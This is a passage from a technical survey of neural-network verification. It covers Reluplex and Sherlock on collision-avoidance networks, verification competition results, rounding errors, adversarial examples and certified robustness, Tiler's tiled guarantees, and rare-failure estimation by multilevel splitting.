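which is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if all three are false. The network adds up the results for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if some choice of true and false satisfies the whole formula.

The inputs also have to be 0 or 1 rather than something in between. One way to ensure this is to compute x − relu(2x − 1) for each input, which equals the smaller of x and 1 − x, and require it to be zero. (The expression that Katz and colleagues use for this step contains a slip, since it also admits x = 0.5. The simpler condition repairs the argument.)

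This result concerns the worst case, so a particular trained network may still be easy to check. But the result explains why every exact tool needs a time limit.

### What Reluplex settled for collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and an experimental version replaced the table with 45 networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, 300 relu units across six hidden layers, and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns in either direction. The system gives the advice with the lowest score. Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, which Katz and colleagues considered insufficient for networks that accept a continuous range of inputs.

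They checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on only one:

| Property | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Time for completed checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 hours |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 hours |
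| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 11 hours |
| Consistent advice in a particular region (six properties) | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 100 hours |

The 84 proofs for an intruder directly ahead improve most clearly on simulation, because they rule out a wrong "clear of conflict" for every combination of the five inputs in the regions they cover.

The refutations are less impressive. One showed that a network that had just advised a weak left turn could advise something other than "weak left" or "clear of conflict" despite a large vertical separation. Reluplex took 11 hours to find an example, and simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy. Katz and colleagues later judged the 35 failures of the second property to be acceptable behaviour, so the fault there lay in the property. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they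 may keep recommending a turn even when the intruder is far away.

### Finding the range itself

Reluplex checks whether given limits hold. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool, Sherlock, that calculates the limits, as Zakrzewski's grid did. Sherlock takes a relu network, a set of inputs and a tolerance δ. It returns an interval [l, u] that contains every possible output for those inputs and exceeds the true range by at most δ at either end. An engineer can compare this interval directly with M_lo and M_up.

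Sherlock finds the upper limit by alternating between two kinds of search:

1. Pick a sample input and run the network.
2. Climb from there. Within a region where no unit changes state, the network is linear, so the tool can calculate the best step exactly. It repeats this until the output stops rising, at some value v.
3. Ask a solver whether any input in the whole set gives an output of at least v + δ.
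4. If so, continue climbing from the input that the solver found. If not, v + δ is a valid upper limit.

The solver in step 3 works on a mixed-integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a unit with input z and output a, the conditions are

a ≥ z, a ≤ z + M·t, a ≥ 0, a ≤ M·(1 − t),

where M is a large constant and t is either 0 or 1. With t = 0 they force a = z, so the unit is on. With t = 1 they force a = 0, so it is off. The procedure always ends, because each successful answer from the solver raises the output by at least δ.

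The example network shows why both searches matter. Suppose the first sample is x = 0.3 and δ = 0.001. The output is 0 and the graph is flat there, so climbing cannot increase the output. The solver then looks for an output of at least 0.001 and finds an input just inside the spike, such as 0.520001. From there a single climb reaches 5 at x = 0.525. The solver finds no input with an output of 5.001 or above, so the upper limit is 5.001.

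Without the solver, the search would have stopped at 0. A random starting point lands on the spike only 1 per cent of the time, hardly more often than it lands in the failure set. Climbing helps much more when a fault has broad slopes, because many starting points then lead to it. Climbing also takes little computation, so Sherlock uses it to find high outputs quickly and uses the solver only to look for a higher one or rule it out.

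Dutta and colleagues used Sherlock on a controller with three inputs and 500 hidden units, and found that its commands stay between −2.688 and 3.003. They give the example of a controller that commands a car's throttle beyond its rated limit. Finding such an error during design avoids having to monitor the output in operation, when the system may be unable to recover gracefully.

They also compared Sherlock with Reluplex on randomly generated networks, 100 of each design, with a limit of 20 minutes per network. For networks with two inputs and 20 hidden units, Sherlock found the range for all 100 and Reluplex for 66. With ten inputs, 250 hidden units and half of the possible connections present, neither tool found the range for any. The comparison favours Sherlock somewhat, because Reluplex had to find each range through repeated yes-or-no questions, and many of its runs ended in a software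 error. Size alone did not determine the difficulty, since Sherlock found the range of a trained network with two inputs and 1,500 hidden units in under ten minutes.

### The tools in 2026

Researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition since 2020. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The 24 benchmarks contain 3,373 instances, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

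The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances, with an average time limit of just under two minutes per instance. In 2017, Reluplex took more than four days on one ACAS Xu property.

The winning approach combines *linear bound propagation* with *branch and bound*. Linear bound propagation replaces the fixed limits of interval propagation with straight lines. If the input z of a relu unit can lie anywhere between l < 0 and u > 0, its output is never above the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and never below α·z for any α between 0 and 1. The tool carries these lines through the network and adjusts the values of α to get the tightest bounds. Because the lines still depend on x, slopes with opposite signs can cancel.

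For the example network on [0, 1], this narrows the range from [−950, 950] to about [−494, 499], which still doesn't settle the question. Branch and bound then divides the problem into cases, as Reluplex does. Splitting on the second unit separates the inputs below 0.525 from those above it. After this one split, the linear bounds on the two parts together give exactly [0, 5], which interval propagation could not achieve with hundreds of pieces.

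Two of the weaker entries found many counterexamples with searches that need little computation. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool, looks for counterexamples by following the slope of the network, then tries to prove the property using linear bounds without any splitting. It found 85 per cent as many counterexamples as the winner (1,007) but only 27 per cent as many proofs (544). SobolBox treats the network as a black box. It evaluates evenly spread sample points, then searches for extreme outputs starting from the most promising ones. On the ACAS Xu instances it found 42 of the 47 counterexamples. If the extremes it finds stay within the limits, it reports that the property holds, which its developer describes as a high-confidence but unsound answer. Like earlier range checks at test points, it can miss a violation at an input it never evaluates.

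The 94 per cent does not measure the share of real networks that a tool can verify, because people who propose benchmarks often leave out questions that are too easy, and they also choose networks that the tools can handle. The winner solved 38 of 60 problems in one benchmark designed to include problems that had defeated a leading tool.

The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million, but the largest ones often had few inputs that could vary. One family had up to 67 million parameters and only two inputs. For networks with thousands of inputs, each question usually covered only a small region around one picture. The winner settled 160 of 200 such questions for image classifiers with up to 3.8 million parameters and 3,072 inputs. The two image transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000 parameters because their designers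 shrank them to make verification feasible. Proofs for current language models would have to work at a far larger scale.

Verification tools can readily handle range checks in the older sense. Collins Aerospace contributed a benchmark with networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from 400 to 800 sensor values. Some of the properties require the estimate to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges. Seven tools solved all 62 instances.

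### Errors in the tools and in the arithmetic

A region proof is only as reliable as the program that produces it. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and the fourth-placed tool gave 94. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had a coding assistant, Claude Code, write it over two months. The correct answer to an instance is usually unknown in advance, so an invalid proof can go unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues propose, as a long-term goal, that tools supply proofs that a separate program can check.

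A mathematically correct proof may not hold for the running program, because many tools prove results for exact real arithmetic, while a computer rounds after every operation. In real arithmetic, the example network's output is never negative. But at x ≈ 0.9000018, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic gives about −0.00003 instead of 0, because the three large terms no longer cancel exactly. A proof that the output never falls below zero would therefore be wrong about the running program. The discrepancy is harmless if the limits are [−1, 1].

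The tools also round their calculations. Katz and colleagues used floating-point numbers in Reluplex because exact fractions would have slowed it down by at least a factor of ten. They measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded 10^−6. They acknowledged that these measures increase confidence but don't guarantee a sound result.

The competition organisers had to decide what counts as a counterexample when rounding affects the result. Earlier editions allowed a small tolerance on the conditions, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample that narrowly failed to violate it. In 2026, the organisers ran every proposed counterexample in one fixed software version. The input had to meet its conditions exactly, but the output could miss the conditions for a violation by up to 10^−4. A tool still received its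 points for such a near miss, but the result did not count as evidence against another tool's proof. This makes the scoring repeatable, though the same input could still pass on one computer and fail on another.

A proof can account for rounding by widening every interval enough to cover the possible error. The verification tool PyRAT offers this on ordinary processors. The proof must still match the hardware and software in use, because adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding. An engineer can also leave a wide margin between the proved range and the required limits. If a separate calculation shows that the rounding error is smaller than this margin, the range check also holds for the running program.

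### Deciding what to prove

Every method in this section needs a property and a set of inputs in mathematical form. These are easy to write down for a fuel gauge or a collision-avoidance network, although the 35 acceptable "failures" of ACAS Xu show that even experts can choose the wrong property. Other input sets, such as all pictures of a road with a car ahead, have no known formula.

One benchmark avoids the problem by placing a second network in front of the one under test. This generator produces a picture of a car from a requested distance and four numbers that control the surroundings, and the network under test estimates the distance from the picture. Together they form one network with five inputs, and the property requires the estimate to be close to the requested distance. The winner settled 20 of the 21 instances. As with Zakrzewski's simulated fuel sensors, the proofs depend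 on the model in front, so they cover only pictures that the generator can produce.

### Networks that solve equations

Networks that solve differential equations are natural candidates for region proofs because the equation itself serves as the specification. For example, the equation u′ = −u with u(0) = 1 has the exact solution e^(−t). Training a network u(t) to approximate this solution usually involves computing the residual, r(t) = u′(t) + u(t), at a finite set of points and pushing it towards zero. As with other sampled checks, small residuals establish only that the network nearly satisfies the equation at the points tested.

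If the residual equaled the output of the example network, it would be zero at all 21 points of the coarse grid. But the spike has an area of 0.025, so the network's solution would be wrong by about that amount just after the spike.

A bound on the residual over the whole domain gives a guarantee about the solution. If u(0) = 1 and |r(t)| ≤ ε for every t, then

|u(t) − e^(−t)| ≤ ε·(1 − e^(−t)).

A range check on the residual therefore also checks the error in the solution, and the engineer doesn't need to know the solution in advance. The calculation is harder than an ordinary range proof because the tool has to bound the network's derivative as well as its output.

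Control engineers face a similar task when they prove that a controller is stable. They look for a quantity that falls along every possible path of the system, as a pendulum's energy falls because of friction. The quantity has to fall at every state in a region, so checking a sample of states is not enough. The 2026 competition included 80 instances of this kind for a simplified drone with four rotors. The benchmark's designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so that the tools could handle the problem. A proof therefore applies to the approximate drone, and extending it to the original equations requires a separate bound on the approximation error over the same region.

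## Adversarial examples and guarantees around sampled points, from 2013

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues found that image classifiers with low error on their test sets failed on *adversarial examples*, pictures that looked the same as ones they had classified correctly. From 2016, researchers tried to prove local robustness around individual test pictures, meaning that the classifier assigns the same class to every input within a stated distance. Such a proof covers all the untested inputs within that distance of a test point, but someone still has to choose the test points and the distance.

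### Small changes that random noise misses

Szegedy and colleagues took a correctly classified picture x and a wrong class t, and looked for the smallest change r, measured as a straight-line distance, that made the network assign x + r to class t. The exact minimum is hard to find, so they used L-BFGS, an approximate method that improves r step by step, as Huang and colleagues explain in their 2018 survey.

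One of their networks misclassified fewer than 2 per cent of the handwritten digits in its test set. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel made it misclassify every digit in a sample. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, some 16 times as large, left the digits hardly legible, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy note in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the changes to photographs could be too small for the human eye to see. Networks with a different design or different training data often misclassified the same altered pictures. A second network is therefore a poor safeguard, much like the separately written programs that failed on the same inputs in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

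Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples arise mainly because networks behave too much like linear functions, whereas earlier explanations had blamed nonlinearity and overfitting. A linear classifier shows why random noise is much less effective than an adversarial change of the same size. Suppose the classifier computes a score s(x) = Σ w_i·x_i + b, and a positive score means the right class. Moving every pixel by ε in its most harmful direction lowers the score by ε·Σ|w_i|. If each pixel instead moves up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by only ε·√(Σ w_i²).

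For a picture with 10,000 pixels, weights that are all 0.05 or −0.05, and ε = 0.01, the chosen change lowers the score by 5, while a random change typically moves it by 0.05. If the score was 2, the chosen change takes it to −3. A random change would have to move the score by 40 times the typical amount to bring it to zero, which has a probability below 10^-347. A chosen change of just over 0.004 per pixel is enough to make the score negative.

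The *fast gradient sign method* applies the same idea to a whole network. It computes how the network's error changes with each pixel's value, then changes each value by ε in the direction that increases the error.

### Rare failures close to every test point

An engineer could test the linear classifier on 20 billion random changes without finding a failure, and correctly conclude from the zero-failure bound, with very high confidence, that the failure probability is below 10^-9. An attacker could still find a failure with one calculation.

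A low failure probability does not imply safety against a chosen change to the input. Let F be the set of inputs on which the network fails. A low failure probability means that a random input x rarely lies in F, while safety against a chosen change means that no point of F lies within some distance d of x. F can have a tiny probability and still come within d of almost every test point.

Martin Azizyan described the extreme case in a discussion of these results, recorded in *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*. A classifier could be wrong on a dense set, one with members arbitrarily close to every input, without any effect on its average error. The fractions form such a set on the number line, since every number has fractions arbitrarily close to it, yet their total length is zero. A network with continuous scores can come close to this case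 but can't fail on exactly such a set, because a clear mistake at one point extends to the points immediately around it.

In the same discussion, David Choi wondered whether the problem might be common to all spaces with very many dimensions, where most of a region's volume lies near its surface. In a cube with 3,072 dimensions, one for each colour value of a small picture, 99.8 per cent of the volume lies within a thousandth of the side length from a face. If the regions a network assigns to a single class had similar shapes, nearly every picture would be close to a boundary. Real pictures don't fill such regions evenly, so this argument is only suggestive.

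The relevant claim depends on the use. No adversary chooses the noise in a fuel sensor, so a failure probability under realistic noise is reasonable evidence for a fuel gauge. Goodfellow and Papernot likewise considered tests on naturally occurring inputs sufficient for traditional applications, but not for security.

Searching for adversarial examples is still a test at individual points, and a failed search may mean only that the search was weak. Goodfellow and Papernot warn that a network can withstand the fast gradient sign method but fail against a slower one. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) compared several searches on a single network and 500 handwritten digits. With ε = 0.2, the fast method changed the network's classification of 71 per cent of the digits, at an average distance of 0.15. A slower method that selects the most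 influential pixels succeeded on 92 per cent, at an average distance of 0.11.

### A search through discrete steps

Huang and colleagues designed their tool, DLV, to find a misclassification whenever one exists. It starts with a picture and a region around it in which a person would see no change of class. It moves through the region in fixed steps, called manipulations, and checks the network's classification after each one. If the steps cover the region and the classification never changes, the tool reports that the network is safe there.

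The class could still change between two steps and change back. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the manipulations are *minimal*, so that any change of class within a step would show up at one of its ends. This is natural for stored pictures, because a pixel has only 256 levels, with nothing between neighbouring levels. But if each pixel of a 28 × 28 digit can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are already 3^784 pictures to check, or about 10^374. Huang and colleagues call such a search impractical and acknowledge that computing minimal manipulations is also impractical.

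In one of their experiments, the steps were too coarse to show that a region contained both classes. They trained a network on 5,000 points to tell whether a point in the plane lies above or below a curve, and it was more than 99 per cent accurate. They then checked a square extending one unit in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). The centre and the eight surrounding points all had the same class, although the square contained points on both sides of the curve. The check on the example network failed in the same way, but this was an ordinary trained network.

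DLV then continued the search in the first hidden layer. It selected two of the layer's 20 units, varied their values in steps, and mapped the results back to the input. This produced different test points, one of which revealed the change of class. The search becomes finer with each deeper layer, but this doesn't establish that the last set of steps is fine enough.

A Lipschitz constant could replace the assumption of minimality. If a class leads its rivals at a grid point by more than the lead can change before the next grid point, the predicted class cannot change between the two points. This is Zakrzewski's argument applied to classes, and it needs as many grid points.

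To handle large networks, Huang and colleagues made further assumptions:

- They divided the units into groups, called features, and assumed that the groups act independently. With two groups of ten units and two choices per unit, this reduces 2^20 = 1,048,576 combinations to 2 × 2^10 = 2,048. A misclassification that requires changes in both groups at once could be among those left out.
- They varied only the units whose values were furthest from the layer's average. For the digits, this meant at most 150 of 21,632 units in the first hidden layer.

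DLV found a misclassification for 52 per cent of the 500 digits with up to 75 units, and for 98 per cent with up to 450. Failing to find one with up to 75 units therefore gave little reason to think that a digit was safe from other changes.

On a network with 138 million parameters, DLV reported a street-sign photograph as safe after checking 20,000 of the units in the second layer (0.6 per cent). Goodfellow and Papernot objected that an adversarial example could evade detection by changing a unit that DLV had treated as irrelevant. The failures DLV found were more convincing, because running the network confirms them without relying on such assumptions. In about 20 minutes, it altered an image of a stop sign so that a traffic-sign network classified it as a speed limit of 30.

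### Sampled centres and arbitrary neighbourhoods

Reluplex and its successors do not need such assumptions because they check a whole region of inputs at once. Goodfellow and Papernot pointed out two limits that remain even when every local proof is valid.

Nobody can list all the inputs around which a classifier should be stable, so robustness is proved only in regions centred on a sample of inputs from a test set. Suppose an engineer proves robustness for 10,000 handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. A new digit falls outside all these regions if it differs from each of the 10,000 by more than 0.1 in at least one pixel, and even a slightly different pen stroke is usually enough to cause this.

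Statistics can partly fill this gap. Local robustness either holds or fails at each input, so an engineer can check it at randomly drawn inputs and apply the zero-failure bound. If proofs succeed at 299 independent random draws from the pictures seen in operation, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of such pictures lack local robustness. This is a stronger result than 299 correct answers, because it also covers small changes an attacker might choose to make to typical pictures. It still depends on the input distribution, and an attacker who can submit any picture doesn't have to start from a typical one.

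The other limit is the size and shape of the neighbourhood. Researchers usually choose a small one, because people agree that all the pictures in it show the same thing. Goodfellow and Papernot call these neighbourhoods somewhat arbitrary and conservative, since the true region where the class stays the same is presumably larger and less regular. For example, people still read the same digit when it moves one pixel to the left, but the move changes many pixels from black to white. A simple distance limit that allows this shift also allows changes that turn one digit into another.

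A network can give stable answers that are wrong. For example, a network that labels every traffic light green is locally robust at every picture. Researchers can choose to count only proofs around correctly classified centres, but Yang and Rinard point out in *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) that the centre is the only input in the region for which anyone has specified the correct answer. In classification, the centre's correct label probably applies throughout a very small region, but when a network estimates a distance or an angle, the correct value changes from point to point.

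### Covering every possible picture with tiles

Yang and Rinard proposed covering all relevant inputs instead of only the regions around a few of them. They describe the world by a small number of variables, called its state, and use a model of the camera or sensor to determine which inputs each state can produce. The state also determines the correct answer. Zakrzewski had earlier done something similar for a fuel tank, placing a grid over its physical states and simulating the sensor readings.

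In their main case study, a camera looks along an idealised road with a centreline and two side lines. Only its sideways position, from −40 to 40 units, and its viewing angle, from −60 to 60 degrees, can vary. (One unit represents about 5 centimetres.) A network with two convolutional layers and a layer of 100 units estimates both values from a picture of 32 × 32 pixels. The method, called Tiler, works as follows:

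1. Divide the states into small tiles, for example positions from 10.0 to 10.1 and angles from 5.0 to 5.1 degrees.
2. Record the range [l, u] of correct answers within the tile.
3. For each pixel, calculate the darkest and brightest values that any state in the tile can produce. Together, these ranges form a box that contains every possible picture from that tile.
4. Use a region-proof tool to find a range [l′, u′] that contains the network's output for every picture in the box.
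5. Calculate the error bound max(u′ − l, u − l′). The largest bound over all tiles holds for every possible picture.

If the correct position lies between 10.0 and 10.1 and the output between 9.8 and 10.3, the error is at most 0.3.

With tiles of 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees, there were 960,000 tiles and four optimisation problems for each. Solving them took about 15 hours on 40 processors. Yang and Rinard also sampled camera positions within each tile and recorded the largest errors:

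| Quantity | Largest error found by sampling | Proven upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 9.12 units (46 cm) | 12.66 units (63 cm) |
| Angle | 4.08 degrees | 7.13 degrees |

Sampling gives a lower bound on the worst error and Tiler gives an upper bound, so the true worst position error is between 46 and 63 centimetres. That is large for a lane 2.5 metres wide, but the bounds also show where large errors can occur. For 99 per cent of the states, the position error is below 2.65 units, or about 13 centimetres.

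Part of the gap between the columns comes from the method, which would give even a perfect network an error bound as wide as the tile. The boxes also contain pictures that no camera position can produce, because the method lets each pixel vary separately. Smaller tiles reduce both effects but take longer to check. Yang and Rinard therefore started with larger tiles and divided only those that failed. This brought 99.7 per cent of the states within chosen error limits in 9 hours, compared with 45.5 hours using small tiles throughout.

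In the second case study, a network had to decide whether a sign was square, triangular or round from distances that a laser scanner measured along 1,024 beams. Yang and Rinard verified the answer for 96.9 per cent of the tiled area with 5,400 tiles per shape, and for 98.6 per cent with 21,600. They verified every tile for triangular signs. The guarantee is partly statistical because the assumed measurement noise has no upper limit. For any state in a verified tile, the probability that all 1,024 readings fall within the covered range is above 99.9 per cent.

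The stored boxes can also flag unfamiliar inputs, which the Aston guidelines did using the density of training data. In the road study, Yang and Rinard checked whether a new picture lay in any box. The check accepted all 500 valid pictures and rejected all 500 with added noise and all 500 of a wider road with a double centreline.

Tiler needs a state with few variables and an accurate model of how each state produces an input. The picture can have many pixels, but the number of tiles grows with the number of state variables. Adding a variable with 1,000 steps would increase the 15 hours to about 1.7 years on the same processors. The guarantee also covers only the modelled world, which in the road study has no shadows or other cars. Researchers have since used a similar approach for more complex synthetic scenes, using rendering programs that calculate each pixel's range of values over a region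 of camera positions.

### When sampled slopes look too gentle

A Lipschitz constant can also guarantee local robustness. If the highest class score exceeds the second highest by m, and that gap can't change by more than K per unit of distance, the predicted class stays the same at any distance less than m/K. Constants computed from the weights of a deep network are often so large that this distance is too small to be useful.

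In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018), Weng and colleagues proposed estimating K from samples. To compute their CLEVER score, a program draws batches of random points around the picture, calculates how steeply the lead changes at each point, and keeps the steepest value from each batch. It then fits a probability distribution for extreme values to these maxima and takes the distribution's estimated upper end as K. The score is m/K, capped at the radius within which the points were drawn.

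The example network shows how this can go wrong. An output below 1 counts as one class and an output above 1 as another. At x = 0.5 the output is 0, so the lead is 1, and the class changes at x = 0.521. With the true K of 1000, the guaranteed distance is 0.001, which is valid but much smaller than the real distance of 0.021. If K is instead estimated from random points within 0.1 of x, only 5 per cent of that interval lies on the spike, and the slope is zero elsewhere. If all the points miss the spike, the estimated K is zero and the score is 0.1, almost five times the real distance. With a spike a thousand times narrower, 1,000 random points would all miss it about 95 per cent of the time. Fitting a distribution to the batch maxima doesn't help when the points miss the spike, because every maximum is zero.

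Goodfellow made the general objection in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018). A security guarantee needs a lower limit on the size of the change that fools a network, and an estimate of that limit can be too high. One cause is *gradient masking*, where a network's slopes are a poor guide to how its output changes over larger distances. Suppose an engineer puts a rounding step in front of a classifier, as Jia and Rinard did for collision avoidance. Almost every sampled slope is then zero, so the CLEVER score takes its maximum value, but a tiny change can still push an input across a rounding boundary and alter the class.

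Weng and colleagues replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, proposing to replace such a step with a smooth approximation when calculating the slopes. This addresses Goodfellow's example if the evaluator knows about the step. The score is still not a guarantee, because the smoothed network can be steep between the sampled points. CLEVER remains useful for comparing networks, as a test set is. A guarantee requires K to be calculated from the weights. Weng and colleagues also published such a method in 2018, and Yang and Rinard list it among those that can supply output bounds for Tiler.

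### Certified robustness in 2026

Current tools can prove local robustness without DLV's assumptions, but on smaller networks. The street-sign network that DLV examined in 2016 had 36 times as many parameters as the largest image classifier in the 2026 competition results given in the previous section, and its input images had 49 times as many colour values.

The proofs also apply only to selected pictures and distances. A system could avoid relying on sampled centres by running a proof tool on each picture as it arrives, but the proofs are often too slow for this. The new picture has no label, so even if a proof showed that small changes can't alter the network's answer, the answer could be wrong.

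## Estimating rare failures in deep networks, from 2018

Around 2018, researchers returned to random sampling because region proofs were impractical for many networks in everyday use, and a verdict of "holds" or "fails" doesn't show how common failures are. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) ran ERAN, which they describe as the most scalable proof tool, on five photo classifiers with 15 to 50 million hidden units, and it timed out on all of them.

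Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, illustrate the other drawback with a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly make some mistakes, so the manufacturer learns little from a counterexample. To decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, the manufacturer needs to know how often the mistakes occur.

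### Probabilistic robustness

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that local robustness is too strong a requirement when nobody is attacking the network, because a failure at a very unlikely input may be acceptable. It is also too weak, because it covers only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs. Requiring it at every input would fix this, but no classifier that uses two or more classes on a connected domain could meet that requirement, because inputs on either side of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together.

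They propose *probabilistic robustness* instead. Two inputs x and x′ come independently from the input distribution, and the network has to satisfy

P( ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k·‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ d ) ≥ 1 − ε.

If two random inputs are close, their outputs must nearly always be close too. This is the Lipschitz condition from the grid method, except that up to a fraction ε of the close pairs may violate it. For the example network with uniform inputs, k = 10 and d = 0.0001, about 1 per cent of close pairs violate the condition, nearly all of them on the spike. The network therefore passes with ε = 0.02 and fails with ε = 0.005.

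To check the condition, Mangal and colleagues join two copies of the network, so that a pair of inputs becomes a single input. A program then works backwards from the violation to find regions that contain every violating pair, along with some harmless ones. Random points are sampled inside these regions to estimate how much of their probability belongs to real violations. The estimate has no confidence level and assumes a known input distribution. If the distribution is unknown, they suggest using a standard one, which they say still gives useful information. Their paper is a short proposal without experiments. The method would be difficult to apply to photographs, because two independently chosen photographs are almost never close to each other.

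Worst-case guarantees are easiest to justify when someone is choosing inputs to cause a failure, and Webb and colleagues concede that their method may be unsuitable in that setting. A region proof also stays valid if the input distribution changes, whereas a failure probability must be recalculated.

In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), Robey argues that training against the worst case is overly conservative, and uses a framework that requires robustness to most changes instead of all of them. But *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) reports that existing robustness measures often disagree and that probabilistic ones tend to overestimate robustness.

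### Multilevel splitting

Direct sampling is inefficient when failures are rare, because a test that only records a pass doesn't show where to sample next. Webb and colleagues therefore replace pass or fail with a margin s(x), which is negative when the property holds and zero or more when it fails. For an upper output limit M_up, s(x) = f(x) − M_up. For a classifier, s(x) is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. Margins of −5 and −0.01 are both passes, but −0.01 is close to a failure.

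*Multilevel splitting* uses a series of rising levels L_1 < L_2 < … < L_K = 0 and breaks the failure probability into a chain:

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2, given s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

The chance of reaching a national chess final can be written as a product in the same way. It is the share of players who win their local round, times the share of local winners who win their regional round, and so on. Each share is large enough to measure, even if very few players reach the final.

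The procedure chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N points, say 10,000, from the input distribution and compute their margins.
2. Set the next level at the margin of the 1,000th highest point, so that a tenth of the points reach it. If that margin is above zero, set the level at zero.
3. Discard the points below the level and copy the others at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy through M small random steps, cancelling any step that takes it below the level or out of the domain. (If the input distribution isn't uniform, a further rule cancels some steps towards less likely inputs.)
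5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

Suppose a network has six inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1, and fails when all six are at least 0.9. The failure probability is 0.1^6, or one in a million. If the margin is the smallest input minus 0.9, the levels come out close to these:

| Stage | Points kept have every input at or above | Share of the domain |
|---|---|---|
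| 1 | 0.319 | 10^-1 |
| 2 | 0.536 | 10^-2 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 10^-3 |
| 4 | 0.785 | 10^-4 |
| 5 | 0.853 | 10^-5 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 10^-6 |

With 10,000 independent points at every stage, the estimate would have a standard error of about 7 per cent. It would take 60,000 points in total, while direct sampling would need about 185 million for the same precision.

The real saving is smaller because each step a copy takes in step 4 requires another run of the network. With 100 steps per copy, the five rounds of moves between the six stages take 5 million runs, still 37 times fewer than direct sampling. With 1,000 steps, which Webb and colleagues used in their main test, they take 50 million runs, and the saving falls to less than a factor of four. The saving grows quickly for rarer failures, because each tenfold drop in the failure probability adds only one stage to splitting but multiplies the number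 of runs for direct sampling by ten. At a failure probability of 10^-12, splitting with 1,000 steps takes about 110 million runs and direct sampling about 10^14.

However, the points are no longer independent, because many of them descend from the same survivor and may still resemble it after a limited number of steps. The zero-failure bound therefore doesn't apply, and the 7 per cent figure assumes ideal conditions. Webb and colleagues cite a proof that the estimate is right on average if the sampling at each level is perfect and the margin has a continuous distribution. Real runs meet the sampling condition only approximately.

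The procedure also needs a way to stop when the property never fails, since the level would then never reach zero. Webb and colleagues end the run once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, and report a failure probability of zero. That zero is an estimate, so failing inputs may still exist. Finding a failing input during the run proves that the property fails.

The example network violates the condition on the margin. Its margin is exactly −1 on 99 per cent of the domain, so the 1,000th highest of 10,000 margins is also −1. All 10,000 points reach that level, so the stage has a probability of 1 and the published procedure repeats it forever. Keeping only points strictly above the level would solve this case, because about 100 of the 10,000 points land on the spike. With a much narrower spike, all 10,000 points would probably miss it. Splitting is much better than direct sampling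 only if the margin rises gradually towards the failures.

### Tests against known values

Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Proof tools had already shown that, of 500 properties, 172 could fail and 328 always held. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and estimated a failure rate of zero for the rest. Direct sampling with 10 billion points per property missed the failures in eight of the rarest cases. A typical run took about three seconds with splitting and three minutes with direct sampling.

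The eight misses don't contradict the zero-failure bound, which allows a failure probability of up to 3 × 10^-10 at 95 per cent confidence.

Both methods gave similar estimates for the more common failures. Keeping half or a quarter of the points at each stage instead of a tenth introduced noticeable errors, especially for rare failures. These errors were still small compared with the differences between properties.

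The larger tests used image classifiers, with inputs drawn uniformly from within a set distance of one test picture. The biggest network had about 2 million parameters. Splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while direct sampling with 5 million points took about an hour. The two methods agreed where direct sampling was feasible. Splitting can also return estimates for much rarer failures, with a minimum of e^-250 (about 10^-109) in one experiment, but there were no direct-sampling estimates to compare these with.

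That experiment followed a digit classifier as it was trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. Its estimated robustness to changes of up to 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of this training. A list of counterexamples alone would not have shown this decline.

### PROVERO

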